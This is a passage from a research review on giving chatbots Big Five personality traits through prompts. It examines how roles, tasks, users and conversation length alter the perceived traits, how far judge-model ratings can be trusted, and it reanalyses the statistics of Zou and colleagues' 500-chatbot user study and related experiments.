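The neuroticism prompt had the largest effect. The conscientiousness and agreeableness prompts had the smallest, and scores on both traits depended far more on whether the chatbot had to sound rational or emotional. This is probably partly because an ordinary chatbot is already cooperative and organised but rarely anxious. The study used only prompts for high levels, so neuroticism had the most room to rise. In the chat role, every conversation with the neuroticism prompt got the maximum score, leaving no variation within that condition. That also makes ω² larger, much as it does d.

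The roles changed the scores even without a trait prompt. Both the salesperson and the customer seemed more conscientious and less open than the chat partner. In the conversations without a style instruction, role had a larger effect on openness than the openness prompt did (0.42 versus 0.25). The trait prompt's effect on conscientiousness depended heavily on the role. Role and prompt each affected extraversion, and the two hardly interacted.

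Chatbots given different trait prompts were also harder to tell apart when they played a salesperson. Nagao and colleagues plotted the five-trait profiles on a map where similar profiles lie close together, and all the salespeople except the neurotic ones formed a fairly tight cluster. If a company tests a chatbot's personality in open-ended chat and then uses the chatbot in sales, most of what made that personality distinct could disappear.

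In chats with no trait prompt, the instruction to be emotional also raised agreeableness scores and lowered scores for conscientiousness and emotional stability. In one published example, the chatbot told its partner that it felt overwhelmed and lonely when instructed to be emotional, but helped draw up a schedule for Monday when instructed to be rational. The judge was therefore scoring conversations about different subjects, and a sad subject may be enough to make a speaker seem neurotic.

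### The same prompts in four settings

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, used both high and low prompts, one trait at a time, and kept them the same in four settings:

1. small talk, in which the chatbot answered three casual questions
2. a negotiation, in which it was a buyer demanding a refund from a seller
3. a joint decision about which of five artworks to save from a fire
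4. a conversation with someone in distress, such as a person who had failed an exam again

The other speaker was always a chatbot without a trait prompt. Han and colleagues published the study as a preprint and a workshop paper with the same numbers, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

The three scoring methods gave different results. The LIWC counts hardly varied by setting. For example, the count for positive emotion words was about 10.3 for the agreeable chatbot and 4.6 for the disagreeable one in all four settings. This is odd, because small talk was cheerful and negotiation was tense on a separate measure of emotional tone. Either the word counts failed to capture that difference or something about the calculation hid it.

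A trained classifier separated high-trait from low-trait chatbots best in small talk and less well in the negotiation and the artwork task. A judge model given the setting found clear differences in small talk and the artwork task, but weaker ones in the negotiation and the conversation with someone in distress.

### Flexibility or a failed prompt

Han and colleagues argue that the variation resembles human flexibility. They draw on Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a range of momentary states. An extravert is outgoing on average but quieter at a funeral than at a party. On this view, a chatbot that is chatty in small talk and businesslike in a dispute is still expressing its trait. Alternatively, the task instructions and the model's training may have overridden the trait prompt.

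Systematic variation between settings could mean that the chatbot adapts as people do, or that the prompt fails in certain settings, for instance whenever the chatbot has a task to do. Including a baseline chatbot in every setting would help distinguish the two. If the prompt loses its effect, the high and low versions should both move towards the baseline, whereas if the chatbot adapts, the trait should persist in a different form. Han and colleagues note that human extraverts, who are sociable among friends, can become more assertive or even aggressive in a negotiation.

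The buyers' decisions give some support to the flexible view. By the end of the negotiation, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund they first demanded, while disagreeable ones mostly stayed below 10%. The agreeableness prompt clearly still affected behavior in the setting where the judge detected weaker differences. The evidence for extraversion is much weaker. Extraverted buyers reached a deal in 10% of negotiations and introverted buyers in 20%, but all the reported rates are multiples of ten, so the difference may be a single conversation.

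The clustered salespeople in Nagao and colleagues' study look more like a failure of the prompt, though human salespeople presumably also act more alike at work than at home. Neither study tested people in the same settings, so calling the chatbots' behavior "human-like" is still a guess. The results do show that the effect of a trait prompt depends on the setting. An experimenter needs the conditions to differ in the task that participants will do, even if people would also act alike in that task.

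### How users change the chatbot

Who the chatbot is talking to also matters. *Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025) tested whether chatbots without a trait prompt take on their users' personalities. GPT-4o mini played the users, each with one of 100 exaggerated characters, such as "Chronically Cynical". Seven models each played the chatbot in 1,000 conversations, in scenarios such as buying a car. The chatbot filled in a 50-item questionnaire before the conversation and again after both sides had taken ten turns, the second time with the whole conversation in its input.

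The chatbots' scores tended to move towards the users'. The correlation between a user's score on a trait and the change in the chatbot's score on that trait averaged 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness and 0.31 for extraversion, and was weakest for emotional stability. Users with low emotional stability also tended to make the chatbots more agreeable, perhaps because an upset customer calls for sympathy.

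These changes had a standard deviation of 0.44 to 0.56 points on a 1 to 5 scale, depending on the trait, which is big enough to matter for a manipulation check, although some of that is random variation in the answers. In a longer test with one model, extraversion and emotional stability settled within the first five turns, while conscientiousness kept changing for up to ten. An added instruction not to imitate the user had no significant effect.

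Real users seem to have a smaller influence. Xing and colleagues repeated the analysis with 600 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and found standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.39 points. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4o mini hadn't taken part in those conversations and had to guess the users' personalities from the text.

A check at the first turn measures the chatbot before any user has influenced it. If mirroring works the same way with a trait prompt, which the study didn't test, a reserved planner may become livelier with a lively user. Random assignment gives both conditions a similar mix of users, so mirroring need not reduce the mean shift, but it would still add variance within each condition and lower d. It could also reduce the shift if users match the chatbot's manner, for instance by being curt with the reserved planner.

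### Drift in long conversations

Even without a strong-willed user, a prompted personality can fade as a conversation goes on, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation in a 2024 study, and that they suggested the model gives less weight to the system prompt as other text accumulates. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that this test used Llama 2 70B talking to itself, which differs from how people typically use current chatbots.

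In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They had each model play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. At ten points in each conversation, they interviewed the model to measure its Big Five traits. The scores moved away from the character's known profile and towards those of the same model without a character.

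The drift was stronger when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a trip to Lyon, than when they asked the character about itself. All the conversations fitted within the models' input limits, so exceeding those limits can't explain the drift. More than 100 rounds is far longer than almost any real chat, but a milder version of the same drift would be a problem for the travel planner, whose users want practical help from the start.

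Chatbots can also drift away from their default behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models with no assigned character in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant behaviour in coding and writing tasks but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. Researchers should therefore measure a baseline chatbot at the same turns as the chatbots prompted to show a personality.

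A simple precaution is to score the beginning and end of each conversation separately. If the extraversion prompts shifted scores by 1.8 points in the first three replies and 0.9 in the last three, a check of only the early replies would show twice the difference that users meet at the end, which may be the part they remember when they fill in a questionnaire.

### How far to trust a judge model

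Most of the recent studies here use judge models, so their results depend heavily on how closely the judges' ratings match people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared ratings by 151 people with those of three judge models, none of which rated models from its own developer. The ratings covered behaviours such as caution and boldness instead of the Big Five. Across the 25 models, the correlation between people and judges averaged 0.51 and ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. This agreement is stronger than it looks, because the human ratings were so noisy that even a perfect judge's correlation with them would have stayed below about 0.8. Chatbots prompted to show high or low traits should also be easier to tell apart than 25 ordinary models.

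Some of the errors were systematic, however. The judge models' ratings of wordiness followed the actual word count much more closely than people's did (0.87 against 0.44). The models' questionnaire answers on responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user) correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. That difference is only just significant. If it is real, researchers who use a judge model to confirm a questionnaire result could be confirming something that human readers don't see.

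Language-model judges can also detect traits better than people do. In *PersonaLLM*, GPT-4 identified extraversion correctly in 97% of the stories, compared with 68% for individual readers who didn't know an AI had written them. A judge can therefore help show that the wording changed, but it is a poor substitute for people when the claim is that users notice. Fine-tuning a judge on users' ratings might narrow that gap.

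Gemini had trouble judging the poetry tutors in Jayakumar and colleagues' study. It often labelled both tutors introverted, even though the extraverted one wrote longer answers and used emojis. Its most common reason was some version of "detailed explanation", which any poetry tutor provides. The prompts may also have contributed, since both called for a friendly and conversational expert.

Using a judge from the same family as the chatbot adds another risk, because the judge might favour familiar writing and so misjudge its personality. In *PersonaLLM*, GPT-4 gave GPT-4's stories an average of 5.00, the maximum, for how personal they were. Human readers who didn't know an AI had written them gave them 4.32, and GPT-3.5 gave them 3.55, though these ratings were of quality rather than personality. In *Chameleon LLMs*, GPT-4o mini picked the simulated user's character from four options with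 91% accuracy, but it had also written that user's lines.

Nagao and colleagues chose a judge from a different developer than the chatbot's, then rescored the English conversations with o3-mini, which, like the chatbot, was made by OpenAI. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. This suggests that the neuroticism result doesn't depend on the choice of judge, though they acknowledge it doesn't show that people would agree with either one.

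A more basic problem is that the judges' prompts share adjectives with the trait prompts. Han and colleagues' published instructions for the negotiation judge define the ends of the five traits with 24 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "harsh", all of which also appear in the trait prompts. Nagao and colleagues' judge prompt shares six words with their trait prompts. The overlap is harmless if the chatbot shows its trait through behaviour, because the judge never sees the trait prompt. But if an open-minded planner writes "I'm so curious about your trip!", the judge can match "curious" to its definition without finding any curiosity in the plan. *PersonaLLM* shows that a ban on naming traits doesn't reliably prevent this.

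Researchers can test whether a chatbot is just copying words from its prompt by deleting the prompt's adjectives from the transcripts and rescoring the transcripts. They can also define each trait for the judge in terms of behaviour, such as "asks about places the user hasn't mentioned". If the difference between conditions mostly disappears after either change, the judge was probably detecting the prompt's vocabulary.

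## The experiment with 500 chatbots on five tasks

Zou and colleagues built 500 chatbots with trait prompts, recruited 500 people to use one each, and compared the users' ratings with the chatbots' own questionnaire answers. The ratings came from people who took part in the conversations, unlike ratings from judge models or outside readers. Zou and colleagues posted the paper in November 2024 and revised it in August 2025, and COLM, a conference on language models, accepted it for its 2025 meeting.

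### Design

All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, with prompts that followed the six-slot template. The team used each of its 100 personality descriptions (ten sets of adjectives for each end of each trait) in five tasks:

- **Job interview.** The chatbot plays a human resources representative who looks for signs of initiative and helpfulness in the user.
- **Public service.** It helps the user handle problems at work, such as a crisis or a shortage of resources.
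- **Social support.** It listens to a personal concern and responds with techniques from counselling.
- **Travel planning.** It helps the user plan a trip.
- **Guided learning.** It helps the user understand a complex topic.

The temperature was zero, so random word choice added very little variation, but conversations still differed because users wrote different things. Conversations averaged eight turns, and the whole session took 10 to 15 minutes. Afterwards each user rated the chatbot on the 15-item BFI-2-XS. Of the 433 people who gave demographic details, 331 used conversational AI at least once a week.

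Five traits, two levels and five tasks make 50 conditions, with ten users in each. Each user in a condition had a chatbot with a different set of adjectives, so data from one condition can't show whether an unusual score came from the adjectives or the user. The same sets were used in all five tasks, so the full data could give a rough answer.

### What users noticed

The table shows the users' mean ratings of the target trait on the 1 to 5 scale, with standard deviations in brackets.

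| Trait and level | Job interview | Public service | Social support | Travel planning | Guided learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, high | 3.43 (0.57) | 3.80 (0.47) | 3.83 (0.50) | 4.00 (1.04) | 3.70 (1.07) |
| Openness, low | 3.23 (0.83) | 3.13 (0.89) | 3.23 (0.94) | 3.27 (0.70) | 3.57 (0.61) |
| Conscientiousness, high | 4.00 (0.89) | 3.97 (0.97) | 3.93 (1.00) | 4.60 (0.34) | 4.20 (0.93) |
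| Conscientiousness, low | 3.60 (1.27) | 2.83 (1.21) | 3.97 (1.00) | 3.20 (1.12) | 4.17 (0.71) |
| Extraversion, high | 3.70 (0.74) | 4.37 (0.58) | 3.93 (0.84) | 4.10 (0.65) | 3.90 (0.82) |
| Extraversion, low | 3.40 (0.73) | 2.93 (0.81) | 3.50 (0.92) | 2.93 (1.11) | 3.60 (0.75) |
| Agreeableness, high | 4.20 (0.65) | 4.47 (0.59) | 4.50 (0.48) | 3.27 (1.25) | 4.10 (0.61) |
| Agreeableness, low | 1.57 (1.24) | 2.07 (1.57) | 1.87 (0.79) | 1.50 (0.86) | 1.43 (0.70) |
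| Neuroticism, high | 2.90 (0.97) | 2.60 (0.78) | 2.27 (1.36) | 3.10 (1.31) | 2.93 (1.00) |
| Neuroticism, low | 1.80 (0.65) | 1.90 (0.47) | 1.70 (0.66) | 1.50 (0.48) | 2.03 (0.96) |

In 24 of the 25 comparisons, the high condition scored above the low one. If the prompts had no effect, that would happen less than once in a million studies. The exception is conscientiousness in social support, where the two conditions scored almost the same.

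The effects vary widely in size. The next table gives Cohen's d for each comparison, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Bold marks comparisons with p-values below .05 in the paper.

| Trait | Job interview | Public service | Social support | Travel planning | Guided learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.28 | **0.94** | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | **1.04** | −0.04 | **1.69** | 0.04 |
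| Extraversion | 0.41 | **2.04** | 0.49 | **1.29** | 0.38 |
| Agreeableness | **2.66** | **2.02** | **4.02** | **1.65** | **4.07** |
| Neuroticism | **1.33** | **1.09** | 0.53 | **1.62** | 0.92 |

Users easily noticed the effect of the agreeableness prompts. The extraversion prompts had a very large effect in the public service task (d = 2.04) and a modest one in the job interview task (d = 0.41), though ten ratings per condition are too few to distinguish the modest effect from chance. For conscientiousness, users in two of the tasks rated the careless chatbots about as organised as the careful ones.

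Some of the differences in d come from the spread of the ratings. The agreeableness prompts shifted scores by almost the same amount in guided learning (2.67 points) and the job interview (2.63 points). But d is 4.07 for guided learning and 2.66 for the job interview, because users disagreed more about the unpleasant interviewers. In public service, extraversion and agreeableness have nearly equal d values even though the agreeableness shift is a whole point larger.

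### Counting successes

The number of prompts that worked depends on the threshold. In the first version of the paper, Zou and colleagues shaded cells where the high and low means differed by more than 0.3 points, and used a darker shade for differences above 0.5. Of the 25 comparisons, 19 pass the first cut-off and 17 pass the second. In the caption, they also mention a low standard deviation but don't specify how low, so these counts leave that condition out.

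Only 13 of the 25 comparisons have p-values below .05: all five in public service, four in travel planning, two in the job interview, and one each in social support and guided learning (agreeableness both times). If no prompt had any effect, about one comparison would fall below .05 by chance, so most of the 13 must be real. Openness in public service is borderline, because recalculating its p-value from the rounded table gives about .05.

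The study was too small to show that the other 12 prompts failed. With ten ratings per condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about d = 1.3, and less than a 20% chance of detecting one of d = 0.5. For conscientiousness in guided learning, the difference was only 0.03 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with no shift or with a shift of three quarters of a point, which users might well notice.

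Averaging over the tasks gives a firmer answer. The mean shifts are 2.4 points for agreeableness, 1.0 for neuroticism, 0.7 for extraversion, 0.6 for conscientiousness and 0.5 for openness, and each is roughly three or more standard errors from zero. All five kinds of prompt therefore changed what users perceived, at least on average. (This calculation treats the 50 ratings in each condition as independent. They share only ten sets of adjectives, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.)

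### The variance analysis

As evidence that the prompts worked, Zou and colleagues give a table of F values from what they call an analysis of variance. They read the values as showing that scores vary more between the high and low conditions than within them. But the printed values are ratios of the two conditions' variances, which don't depend on the means.

Agreeableness in social support shows the problem. The standard deviations are 0.79 and 0.48, so the variance ratio is 0.79² / 0.48² = 2.71, which matches the printed F of 2.724 within rounding. An F test of the difference between the means, calculated from the same row, would give about 81. The other 24 printed values also match variance ratios.

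The variance ratios put the results in a strange order:

| Comparison | Mean shift | Printed F | F for the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, guided learning | 2.67 | 1.332 | 83 |
| Agreeableness, social support | 2.63 | 2.724 | 81 |
| Conscientiousness, travel planning | 1.40 | 10.667 | 14 |
| Conscientiousness, guided learning | 0.03 | 1.738 | 0.01 |

In the guided learning task, the agreeableness prompts had the largest d in the study, and users didn't notice the conscientiousness prompts. Yet according to the printed values, the conscientiousness prompts worked better.

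A threshold of 1 makes matters worse. The larger variance is always on top, so the ratio can't fall below 1, and a pair of prompts with no effect would pass. With two groups of ten, even a correct F would have to exceed about 4.4 to be significant at the 5% level.

The ratios reflect consistency rather than success. In travel planning, users agreed that the highly conscientious planners were organised (SD 0.34) but disagreed about the careless ones (SD 1.12). Perhaps some of the careless planners produced tidy itineraries despite their instructions.

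The p-values in the revised paper are mostly sound and match Welch t-tests on the means. The exception is conscientiousness in guided learning, where the printed value is .093, fairly close to significance. A difference of 0.03 points with standard deviations of 0.93 and 0.71 gives a p-value of about .93, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. None of these errors changes the means or the conclusion that the prompts generally worked, but readers couldn't tell from the F table which prompts worked best.

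### High prompts and low prompts

The experiment had no chatbots without a trait prompt, so it doesn't show directly whether the high or the low prompt caused a shift. For each trait, 100 chatbots had a prompt for that trait, and the 400 with a prompt for a different trait can serve as a rough substitute for the missing group. Zou and colleagues report the average rating over all 500, and removing the 100 chatbots' contribution gives the average for the other 400.

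| Trait | High prompt | Prompt for another trait | Low prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.75 | 3.21 | 3.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.14 | 4.00 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 3.74 | 3.27 |
| Agreeableness | 4.11 | 4.03 | 1.69 |
| Neuroticism | 2.76 | 1.97 | 1.79 |

Nearly all the agreeableness effect came from the low prompts. Users found chatbots told to be extremely kind about as agreeable as chatbots with instructions about something else. For neuroticism and openness, the effect came from the high prompts. The middle column is an imperfect baseline because a prompt for one trait can also affect how users see another. For example, a chatbot told to be extremely anxious may also seem less agreeable.

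An experiment with a true baseline found the same asymmetry on a related quality. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) showed 88 people a video of a chatbot handling a parcel return. The chatbot showed high, medium or low service orientation, or gave ordinary GPT-4o replies. Viewers rated ordinary GPT-4o 4.28 for helpfulness, the highly service-oriented version 4.23 and the low version 2.20.

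The low-extraversion prompts didn't produce convincing introverts. Users gave these chatbots average ratings of 2.93 to 3.60, around or above the middle of the scale. Völkel, Mayer and their co-authors had the same difficulty with scripted chatbots in 2022. The 34 people who used each version for four days recognised the extraverted and average chatbots but not the introverted one. A chatbot that answers every message at once, and asks questions because its task requires them, may be unable to seem very withdrawn.

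### The chatbots' own answers

Zou and colleagues gave each chatbot three inventories: the BFI-2-XS, the BFI-2 and the IPIP-NEO-120. Scores for the same trait on different inventories correlated at 0.81 to 0.91, so the chatbots answered consistently. The chatbots agreed much less with the users. The table covers all 500 chatbots. Self-report scores are averaged over the three inventories, and standard deviations are in brackets.

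| Trait | Perceived score | Self-report score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.27 (0.84) | 3.25 (1.09) | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.97 (0.96) | 3.59 (1.21) | 0.24 |
| Extraversion | 3.72 (0.78) | 2.94 (1.12) | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 3.80 (1.14) | 3.72 (1.14) | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | 2.03 (0.88) | 2.46 (1.18) | 0.33 |

Zou and colleagues describe the mean self-report scores and mean user ratings as quite similar, but for extraversion the mean user rating was almost 0.8 points higher. The self-report scores were also more spread out than the user ratings for every trait except agreeableness, as one would expect if the prompts changed questionnaire answers more than they changed users' impressions.

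Zou and colleagues conclude from the weak correlations that self-report questionnaires are a poor way to evaluate a chatbot's personality. This is right as practical advice, because a designer who had seen only the questionnaire scores would expect users to notice all five traits, and would be badly wrong about conscientiousness in two of the five tasks.

The correlations are less good as evidence that the chatbots' answers were inaccurate, for three reasons.

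First, the questionnaire couldn't pick up differences between tasks. Its published prompt contains the personality description and one statement to rate, but not the task instructions. A description should therefore get practically the same score whether the chatbot is meant to plan a trip or comfort someone. Users, however, rated what the chatbot did in one task. For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.44 in public service and −0.03 in social support, which closely follows how visible the prompts' effects were to users. Repeating the questionnaire with the full task prompt would show how much of the gap this explains.

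Second, even a perfect questionnaire would have correlated only modestly with the users' ratings on most traits. If the self-report score simply identified whether a chatbot had the high or the low prompt, the shifts and spreads in the users' ratings imply correlations of about 0.8 for agreeableness, 0.5 for neuroticism, 0.4 for extraversion and 0.3 for conscientiousness and openness among the 100 chatbots prompted for each trait. The reported correlations are lower partly because they also include the 400 chatbots prompted for other traits.

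Third, the users' ratings are noisy. Each score comes from one person answering three items about a chatbot that is new to them. Questionnaires designed for people may also work poorly for chatbots. In another of their experiments, Dregger and colleagues had 135 people check suspicious emails with a chatbot's help and then rate it on the BFI-2-S, a 30-item version of the same inventory. The ratings had poor reliability and didn't sort into the usual five traits. Seven of the items fitted none of the five factors that the analysis extracted. If a single user's rating had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfectly accurate measure could be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.7.

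The weak correlations show that questionnaire answers don't predict one user's impression very well. They don't show how well the answers would predict the average impression of many users, which would matter more to a company releasing a chatbot. Averaging the impressions of several users per chatbot would cancel some of the noise and raise the correlations, though probably not in social support, where the conscientiousness prompts made no visible difference.

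### Training a judge on users' ratings

Zou and colleagues published the 500 transcripts and the users' ratings to help others develop ways to evaluate personality from interactions. One option would be to fine-tune a language model (train it further) on these ratings so that it can act as a judge. Such a judge could learn what ordinary users respond to, and it would score the conversation rather than the prompt.

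The data limit how good a judge can become, because only one user rated each conversation. The model has to learn from ratings that another user might not have shared, and any test against single ratings will understate its accuracy. Each personality description also appears in five conversations, one per task. If some of the five are in the training data and the rest are in the test, the judge may score well by recognising a description's typical wording instead of judging personality. Keeping whole sets of adjectives out of the training data would prevent this. Keeping out a whole task would be a harder test, and a more useful one for a company whose chatbot does a different task.

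### User experience

The users also filled in the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ), a standard set of ratings for how good a product is to use. In travel planning, UEQ scores correlated at 0.76 with perceived conscientiousness, 0.71 with perceived agreeableness and −0.55 with perceived neuroticism. In social support and guided learning, no trait's correlation was stronger than 0.25.

The chatbots' self-report scores were at most weakly correlated with the UEQ; all 25 correlations lay between −0.17 and 0.17. With 433 users spread over five tasks, a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.21 to be significant, so none of these correlations was significant.

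Zou and colleagues treat this contrast as further evidence against self-reports, but the comparison is unfair because the same person gave both the personality rating and the UEQ rating. Someone whose planner suggested a closed museum might rate the planner as disorganised, unkind and unpleasant to use because of that one mistake. That would produce strong correlations even if personality had no influence on the experience. The self-report scores come from a different source, so their correlations with the UEQ ratings are not inflated in this way.

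Comparing the UEQ scores of the high and low conditions directly would avoid this problem, since each person was randomly assigned a chatbot. It would also show whether adding the prompt makes the chatbot better to use, which a designer is more likely to want to know.

### Why the anxious chatbots seemed fairly calm

Users gave the chatbots with high-neuroticism prompts average neuroticism ratings from 2.27 in social support to 3.10 in travel planning, the only task where the average passed the midpoint of 3. The prompts described these chatbots as extremely anxious, tense or something similar, but the average user found them moderately so at most.

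The prompts raised scores by about 0.8 points above those of chatbots with other prompts, but the scores started from about 2. Part of the explanation is therefore that GPT-4o is calm by default, so a moderate increase leaves its scores near the middle.

Users may also have had little evidence to judge from. Psychologists find that people judge a trait more accurately when it has clear outward signs, which *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability* calls the trait-visibility effect. Talkativeness, for example, is easier to see than worry, which can stay private. In *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities*, people judged the personalities of participants in a negotiation role-play. Their judgements of extraversion, openness and agreeableness were better than chance, but those of neuroticism weren't. It's hard to rate someone on the BFI-2-XS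 item "Worries a lot" after eight turns of conversation unless they mention worrying.

The task instructions probably also limited how neurotic the chatbots seemed, since a visibly distressed chatbot would struggle to be a supportive companion. Among the high-neuroticism prompts, social support had the lowest average rating but also the most varied ratings (SD 1.36), so some companions may have seemed anxious and others calm. The adjectives could explain some of this variation. A set containing "irritable" and "depressed" describes a different character from one containing "anxious", and users might see an irritable chatbot as rude rather than neurotic.

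Safety training may also make models less likely to show unpleasant traits. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters and used language models to score how faithful each performance was. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 2.62 for villains, with the sharpest drop between flawed but decent characters and selfish ones. They attribute the decline to the models' training to be helpful and honest.

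The agreeableness results don't fit this explanation well. If training suppressed unpleasant traits in general, the low-agreeableness prompts should have been weak, but they were the strongest in the experiment. The two findings are compatible if rudeness is easier to perform than villainy. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced subtle malice with superficial aggression. This is a weakness in fiction, but superficial aggression is enough for a user to agree that a chatbot "is sometimes rude to others", another of the 15 items.

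Newer evidence also counts against the idea that chatbots are generally blocked from showing neuroticism. When Nagao and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 without any style instruction, the neuroticism prompt accounted for 93% of the variation in neuroticism scores across the roles of chat partner, salesperson and customer. Even the salesperson became clearly neurotic. But those scores came from a judge model that was assessing personality, whereas Zou and colleagues' users were trying to complete tasks. The studies also used different models, adjectives and tasks, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the contrasting results.

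### Why the task mattered

The traits showed most clearly in public service and travel planning, with average shifts of about 1.3 points, compared with 0.8 or 0.9 in the other three tasks. Some of this difference may be noise. Cochran's Q, a standard test for whether the five shifts differ by more than chance, gives p-values of about .04 for extraversion and .03 for conscientiousness, and above .4 for the other traits. With so few ratings per condition, the test is slightly too likely to find differences. So there is moderate evidence that the task changed how visible extraversion and conscientiousness were, and no good evidence that it did for the other traits.

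For those two traits, the pattern makes sense. A travel planner's main product is a plan, and a user can quickly see whether it's organised. A companion chatbot responds to news of a failed exam with sympathy and advice, which reveal little about how organised it is. In guided learning, the chatbots with low-conscientiousness prompts scored 4.17, well above the midpoint. GPT-4o tends to explain things in orderly steps, and an instruction to be careless may not be enough to stop it.

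The job interview may hide introversion for a similar reason, since an interviewer has to lead the conversation and ask questions. Even the low-extraversion interviewers scored 3.40. In public service, the user brings a problem, and the chatbot can either lead the conversation or let the user lead. Nagao and colleagues' salespeople also seemed much alike whatever their trait prompts, except for the neurotic ones, which suggests that a fixed role can hide traits more generally.

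Tasks limit what people reveal too. *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* compared 55 people's descriptions of their own personalities with observers' ratings of how they came across in a practice job interview. The two matched clearly only for extraversion (r = 0.41) and agreeableness (r = 0.33). According to the study, a questionnaire covers typical behaviour across many situations, while the observer sees a short sample from one. Agreement between Zou and colleagues' users and chatbots was weaker than this for extraversion and stronger for agreeableness, but weak agreement isn't unique to chatbots.

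For no obvious reason, the high-agreeableness travel planners scored only 3.27, compared with 4.10 to 4.50 for the same adjectives in the other tasks. The "extremely trustful" planners may have seemed unhelpful because they accepted whatever the user proposed, or a few of the ten users may have been hard to please. The 95% confidence interval for that mean runs from about 2.4 to 4.2, so the true mean could be close to the others.

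## Other experiments in which people use the chatbot

Zou and colleagues asked every user to rate the chatbot's personality. Most other experiments omit this rating and measure the effects of a personality, such as whether people trust the chatbot or enjoy using it. Readers have to infer from other evidence whether users noticed the personality.

### All five traits at once

Rahman and Desai had 150 American adults plan a one-day summer trip to New York with their all-low, all-medium or all-high chatbot, 50 people with each. Users had up to ten minutes and then rated the chatbot on six scales. The table shows the means for five of them.

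| Scale | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |

The sixth scale, likeability, had medians of 4.0, 4.8 and 4.3 out of 5. The medium chatbot scored highest on every measure, and Rahman and Desai describe the result as an inverted U, with both extremes worse than the middle. The evidence is stronger for the low extreme than for the high one. The medium chatbot was significantly better than the low one on all six scales, but significantly better than the high one only on intelligence and likeability. The low and high chatbots didn't differ significantly on any scale. With 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

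Because all five traits changed together, the high chatbot may have lost points for its cheerfulness and gained some for its organisation. One user found its personality exhausting, "like a teenage cheerleader", which suggests that extraversion was the problem. Rahman and Desai also note that praise and thanks tend to accompany traits such as agreeableness and may influence users on their own.

The check on the chatbot's personality used its own questionnaire answers, not participants' ratings. Participants came closest to rating a trait on the likeability scale, which includes the pairs "friendly–unfriendly" and "kind–unkind".

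The likeability ratings give some reason to doubt that the low chatbot came across as intended. It scored low on agreeableness on the questionnaire, yet users gave it a median likeability of 4.0 out of 5. Three of the five items on the likeability scale are about being friendly, kind and nice. In Zou and colleagues' study, users rated the disagreeable chatbots 1.69 for agreeableness. The prompts and scales differ, but a chatbot that people found unkind would be unlikely to reach 4.0. The published comments describe the low chatbot as flat, which suggests neither unkindness nor the anxiety expected with low emotional stability.

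Rahman and Desai also argue that commercial chatbots have moved towards the high-personality pattern that the users in their experiment liked less. They base this on questionnaire scores of unprompted models. A fourth group using ordinary GPT-4o would have tested this claim directly.

### Credibility of search answers

Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, asked 190 participants about the chatbot's personality, but the participants only read screenshots and didn't chat with it. The researchers had GPT-4 answer three questions, about landmarks in Iceland, a recipe for garlic lemon spaghetti and the plot of the film *Song of the Sea*. GPT-4 then rewrote each answer to sound like a person high or low in one trait, with instructions to keep the facts.

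Each participant was assigned one trait and saw one answer showing a high level of it, one showing a low level and one in its original form, each on a different topic. After each answer, they rated its credibility from 1 to 7 and then rated the chatbot's personality.

| Trait | Credibility, high | Credibility, low | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 | < .001 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 | < .001 |
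| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 | .031 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 | .372 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 | .015 |

The prompts passed the basic check, as readers scored the high version above the low version on all five target traits (p < .001 for each). But the original answers didn't always differ significantly from the high or low version, and for neuroticism they seemed even calmer than the answers GPT-4 had rewritten to be low in it. Byeon and colleagues therefore left the originals out of their main comparison.

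Differences in content probably explain much of the large effect of conscientiousness. The highly conscientious answers averaged 208 words and the low ones 141, and Byeon and colleagues found that the longer answers included more information, such as exact measurements and a reminder to book tours early. The low version of the recipe said to boil the spaghetti "'till it's not crunchy". Completeness was one of the five credibility items, so readers who gave this recipe a lower score may have judged it correctly. To test personality separately from quality, a study would need a careless-sounding answer with the same measurements.

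The extraversion result is fragile. When a second analysis predicted credibility from readers' ratings of all five traits together, extraversion's effect was small and just short of significance (p = .06), while conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism still predicted credibility. Both analyses also used very few texts, because each question had only one high and one low answer per trait.

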